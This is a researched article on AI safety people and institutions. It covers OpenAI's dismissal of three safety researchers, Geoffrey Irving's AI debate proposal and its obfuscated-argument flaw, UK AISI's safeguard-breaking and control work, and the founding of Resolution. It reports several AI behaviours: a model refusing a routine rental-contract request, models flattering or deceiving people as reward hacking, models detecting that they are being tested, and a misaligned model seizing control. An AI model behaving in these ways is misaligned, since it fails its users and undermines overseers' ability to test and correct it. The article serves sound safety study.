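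More people left over the summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, Joshua Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. Sales and product executives were leaving in the same months, so the departures alone do not show a quarrel over safety.

Later in July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), which copies the signatories' names from the letter's website, lists 330 people from OpenAI, including Chen, Jain and Guan.

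### The October dismissals and the outside assessors

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

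The three researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a rule on confidential information while raising a legitimate concern. Without the messages in question, an outsider cannot tell how serious the breach was.

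Five weeks later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols that cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings.

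Two days after that, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described precautions at each stage of a model's life. Researchers develop models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. The company tests alignment and monitors behaviour when its own staff use a model, and adds protections against misuse when the public does. This is the early involvement that Chen had argued for in July. The embedded assessors partly answer the objection about independence because they do not report to Glaese or Chen, though they work on OpenAI's premises and under protocols OpenAI has published as its own.

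## Geoffrey Irving at the UK AI Security Institute and Resolution, 2024 to 2026

Debate, the idea that recurs throughout Irving's career, predates Sparrow. He proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two colleagues at OpenAI.

### How debate works

Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each system for exposing the other's mistakes. The judge can know far less than the debaters because the argument narrows to a point the judge can check. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win.

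Suppose a firm has 10,000 invoices and the judge has time to read one. Sales for the year were £5.0 million, but one debater claims £5.5 million. The honest debater asks for monthly figures, and the judge checks that they add up to £5.5 million. A false total can't be split into true parts, so at least one month must be too high. The honest debater picks one, say March, and asks for its daily figures, then picks a day that is too high and asks for the amount of each invoice. Finally, the honest debater picks a false invoice amount and the judge reads that invoice, having checked three sums and one document in all.

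Debate grew out of Christiano's amplification scheme, which repeatedly breaks a hard question into smaller ones. In *Situational Awareness in Government*, an early 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Irving said he liked the scheme but thought some questions would need very deep trees of sub-questions. In debate, an opponent picks the branch that matters, so the tree can be much shallower.

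The mathematics comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In this model, the judge can do only polynomial-time work, meaning the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If a single AI system gives the judge an answer and a proof, the judge can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If two perfect players debate instead, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. It contains questions of the form "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move that wins?", and a debate has the same structure.

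### Arguments that nobody can refute

While at OpenAI, Irving hired the researcher Beth Barnes to test debate with people in all the roles. He described the results in June 2026 to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. People argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several flaws in the rules, but she could not fix one that let a dishonest debater win with a long, complicated argument containing an error neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one would answer that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it. On The Cognitive Revolution, Irving described the tactic as steering the debate to where everything is confusing, which sometimes fooled the judge.

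Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. In the invoice example, the honest debater could see which month was false. Here nobody can, so no branch of the argument leads to a checkable mistake. Irving thinks any form of scalable oversight, including amplification and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, could run into the same problem.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, which UK AISI listed among its research in June 2025. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then disputes one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that point.

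The estimator therefore doesn't have to locate an error. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and one is false. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true, so the conclusion's chance (treating the steps as independent) is only 0.99^100, or about 37%. A prover who doesn't know where the error is cannot show that any particular estimate is badly off. But the same tactic would defeat an honest prover whose 100 steps were all correct, so the method assumes that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small errors in the estimates. The paper argued that, under assumptions of this kind, an honest debater could win with about as much computation as its opponent.

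Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that the paper had turned out to have a flaw, that a revision was coming, and that the problem remained unsolved.

Experiments with AI debaters have not settled it either. The 2018 proposal described debates with dozens of rounds, but Irving said that models' arguments broke down after about two. He also pointed to an experiment led by Akbir Khan in which models argued about stories the judge had not read, and software confirmed that their quotations were genuine. The honest side still won when the researchers turned off this check, though it should have lost its advantage because a capable liar could then have invented quotations. The models may have been poor liars or inclined to tell the truth, and neither can be assumed of a much stronger system.

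Irving regrets how little work the idea received. He and Amanda Askell had called for social scientists to run debate experiments with people, and Barnes ran some, but almost no such work followed for several years. He said he had failed to get the work started at DeepMind, where Sparrow was the closest his team came to it.

### At the AI Security Institute

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 to become a research director at the AI Security Institute (AISI). He started in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. By early 2026 the institute had about 250 staff, close to 100 of them technical. It tests AI models before and after release, tells the UK and other governments what it finds, and helps developers fix weaknesses.

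His job was mostly to advise. In his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, he estimated that 80% of his technical advising was at first on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, 80% was spread across most of the institute's research teams and the rest was on alignment. He also helped with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made in 2024.

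AISI's work on each risk depended on how well people understood it. Developers agree that someone might use a model to help make a biological weapon and have built safeguards against this, which AISI's staff try to break. Irving said in early 2026 that they had succeeded every time, though it was taking longer in the areas that companies defended hardest. There was much less agreement about whether people could lose control of AI systems. When AISI began to study ways of containing an uncooperative model, no developer had any in place, so its researchers had to build the defences themselves before attacking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind.

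AISI's alignment team concentrated on making models honest, which means getting them to tell people what they know with the right degree of confidence. The team also ran the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that AISI launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Irving wrote on Bluesky that about 100 were very promising and that the fund needed another £13–17 million to support them.

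OpenAI covered part of the gap with $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that companies are best placed to do research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of work. OpenAI also wanted to support ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, for subjects such as complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. UK AISI put the fund's total at £27 million when it announced the first 60 grants. *Alex Holness-Tofts*, MATS's profile of the man who ran the fund's strategy and operations, gives £30 million.

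### Why he distrusts current safety methods

Irving argued that theory should be funded because nobody understands machine learning well enough to say when present methods will fail. He told The Cognitive Revolution that flattery and deception in recent models were forms of reward hacking, an old problem in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. People like to hear that their ideas are good and that a task went well, so a model trained on their approval learns to tell them so. He traced reward hacking to computer experiments in the 1950s and saw no sign of a general solution.

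Developers plan to rely on several imperfect protections at once, such as training, monitoring and tests of a model's internal workings. If five protections each miss one dangerous act in ten, and their failures are independent, all five will miss only one in 100,000. Engineers call this 99.999% reliability "five nines". But if the protections all miss the same acts, they will still miss one in ten. Irving expected failures to overlap because developers train away the bad behaviour they can detect, leaving the behaviour their methods miss. He thought the current approach might give a couple of nines at best, or about 99%. As a civil servant he declined to turn this into a probability of disaster, and he thought people who were certain the approach would fail were overconfident too.

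Tests are also becoming less informative because newer models more often detect that they are being tested. One of AISI's responses was to take real coding sessions by its own staff and change a small detail to give the model an opportunity to misbehave in an otherwise genuine setting.

Much of the disagreement between Irving and the AI companies is about generalisation, or how a model behaves in situations unlike its training. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, argued to him in 2018 or 2019 that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would go on behaving well as it grew. Irving doubted this, and he later gave 80,000 Hours an example from his work on Sparrow. One version was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions, but when the DeepMind team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horrible racist poems.

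Tom Reed, who conducted the interview, objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving agreed that they probably do, but said that Anthropic's Claude Fable had just refused to help with his rental contract, apparently mistaking the request for a cyberattack. That refusal was overcautious, and far less worrying than the poems. Neither anecdote can show how a superintelligent system, one well beyond human ability, would behave, but Irving's point is that nobody has evidence from such a system.

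Reed also raised an argument by Rohin Shah, Irving's former DeepMind colleague. Shah argued that models should not learn to attempt to seize power, because developers mostly train them on tasks that last a week or at most a month, which is too short for seizing power to be worthwhile. Irving thought this confused the length of a plan with the length of its parts. A plan lasting years might consist of a week of planning followed by many tasks of a week or less, and a model that can correct its own errors could carry them out in sequence.

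Irving is still fairly confident that the alignment problem has a solution. He said that in computer science theory, the defender usually wins if they can design the rules of the game. He worries that people will not find the right rules in time.

### Leaving AISI and founding Resolution

Irving announced on 15 May 2026 that he was leaving AISI for family reasons. He said that his partner was better off in the United States and that he could do his work in either London or the San Francisco Bay Area. He said he would stay on as an adviser to the institute.

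Irving left DeepMind believing that most technical safety work was best done inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI* he later called this "a bad take" and blamed it partly on groupthink, saying that the companies' advantages had led them to treat the research they were best at as the research that mattered most.

Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and colleagues launched their nonprofit on 10 June 2026 with the post *Sequent*, the organisation's original name. Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI's alignment team. The other four co-founders, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, a research group that studies how training shapes a model's behaviour. The nonprofit's main office is in Berkeley, and it aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

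Two weeks later it changed its name to Resolution. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend had founded a software verification company called Sequent about a month before. The new name refers to both a method of generating proofs in logic and a geometric technique for making a badly behaved shape easier to analyse.

The founders had hoped to raise $100–150 million at first. In July, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reported that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, had promised $108 million outright and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment*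 (2026).

### What Resolution hopes to find out

Resolution's stated aim is to have "higher confidence", before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that the system will be safe. The founders' summary that "alignment is not on track" was used by Clark (2026) in the headline of *Import AI 461*, a newsletter on AI research. The founders argue that companies' current methods are mostly reactive and offer little insight into when they will stop working.

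The founders hope to prove, for a simplified model of training, that a method such as debate makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough data and training time. They do not expect to prove that a real neural network is safe, but they would try to make real training match the simplified model as closely as possible. The result would depend on how well the two match, which only experiments can show.

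Timaeus's work illustrates the gap. Its approach, singular learning theory, began with theorems about an ideal learner that updates its beliefs perfectly on each new piece of data. Language models do not learn that way, and the researchers use approximations that no theorem covers. They hope the theory will still help them identify which data or moments in training most influence a model's behaviour.

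Because no single approach seems likely to succeed, Resolution is pursuing several and expects them to fill gaps in one another. For example, theory might show that honesty is the best strategy in some form of debate, but that result is useless if ordinary training never reaches that strategy. Learning theory could help show whether it does. And if Timaeus's methods show when to intervene in training, scalable oversight could help decide what to change.

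Another line of work concerns personas, the clusters of traits that models pick up from human writing. Researchers have found that a model trained to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws may also start to praise dictators. OpenAI has found that good behaviour can spread in a similar way. If Resolution can learn how personas form and survive training, developers might be able to preserve the good ones in much stronger models. Reed suggested that such experiments would be easier inside a large company. Irving answered that several of the published results came from small, openly available models, and that the companies were doing almost no theory on the subject.

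### Automating the research, and the doubts about it

Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that do research. The founders cite the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and the 2026 disproof by AI of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem. Irving thinks theory is easier to automate than most research because a proof can be checked. People would choose the definitions and questions, and AI systems would propose conjectures and either prove them or look for counterexamples.

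Choosing the definitions is the hard part, though, and a correct proof about the wrong definition is no help. The founders write that they are not confident automation will work in time, even if the AI systems do not work against them, because errors of judgement can be very hard to spot. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by Bowkis and colleagues that Irving worked on.

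Reed questioned this pessimism. Irving had said that a Go program trained only against a weak opponent learns bad habits and then loses to strong players. Reed suggested that if weak human supervision has the same effect on AI systems, it should hold back their abilities as well as their alignment, and superintelligence might not arrive so soon. Irving agreed that this was one argument for slower progress, but thought that the two kinds of failure had different consequences. If 20% of attempts failed in each way, developers would notice the weak models and try again, as DeepMind did when an early version of its Go program AlphaGo looked superhuman in games against itself and then lost to a person. But a powerful misaligned model might take control, which would prevent a second attempt.

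OpenAI is more favourable to learning by trial. It argues that releasing gradually more capable models, with stronger safeguards each time, reveals problems early and provides evidence of what works. Irving agrees that this evidence is worth having, but he and OpenAI disagree about whether it will still apply once models are more capable than the people supervising them.

Joining a company would have given the founders better access to models and training details. They stayed outside partly because safety teams in companies tend to be drawn into urgent work on current products, and partly because, if they found only obstacles, "we might need to yell". Irving later said this phrase gave the wrong impression. He wants Resolution to publish obstacles as it finds them and to value them as much as successes, as complexity theorists do with their famous results on why P versus NP is hard to settle.

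Such results could also support a slowdown. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he thought superintelligence could arrive within two or three years and that the right time to slow down had already passed. He said that a safe training method might be two to ten times slower than an unsafe one, and that competing companies would be unlikely to choose it without government pressure.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the launch post mostly welcomed the plan, and one called it "genuinely promising". Researchers who then joined Resolution had more serious reservations. By September 2026 it had a five-person team working on agent foundations, the theory of how minds reason and pursue goals. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen wrote that most safety research, including the team's own, was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence came soon, and that delaying or stopping the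 race was generally a higher priority. He had also worried that automating alignment research would help make AI more capable generally. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid this by using existing capabilities without trying to improve them, but he did not want the team's arrival to be taken as endorsing everything else Resolution does. The organisation plans to publish some of its future discussions of the issue.
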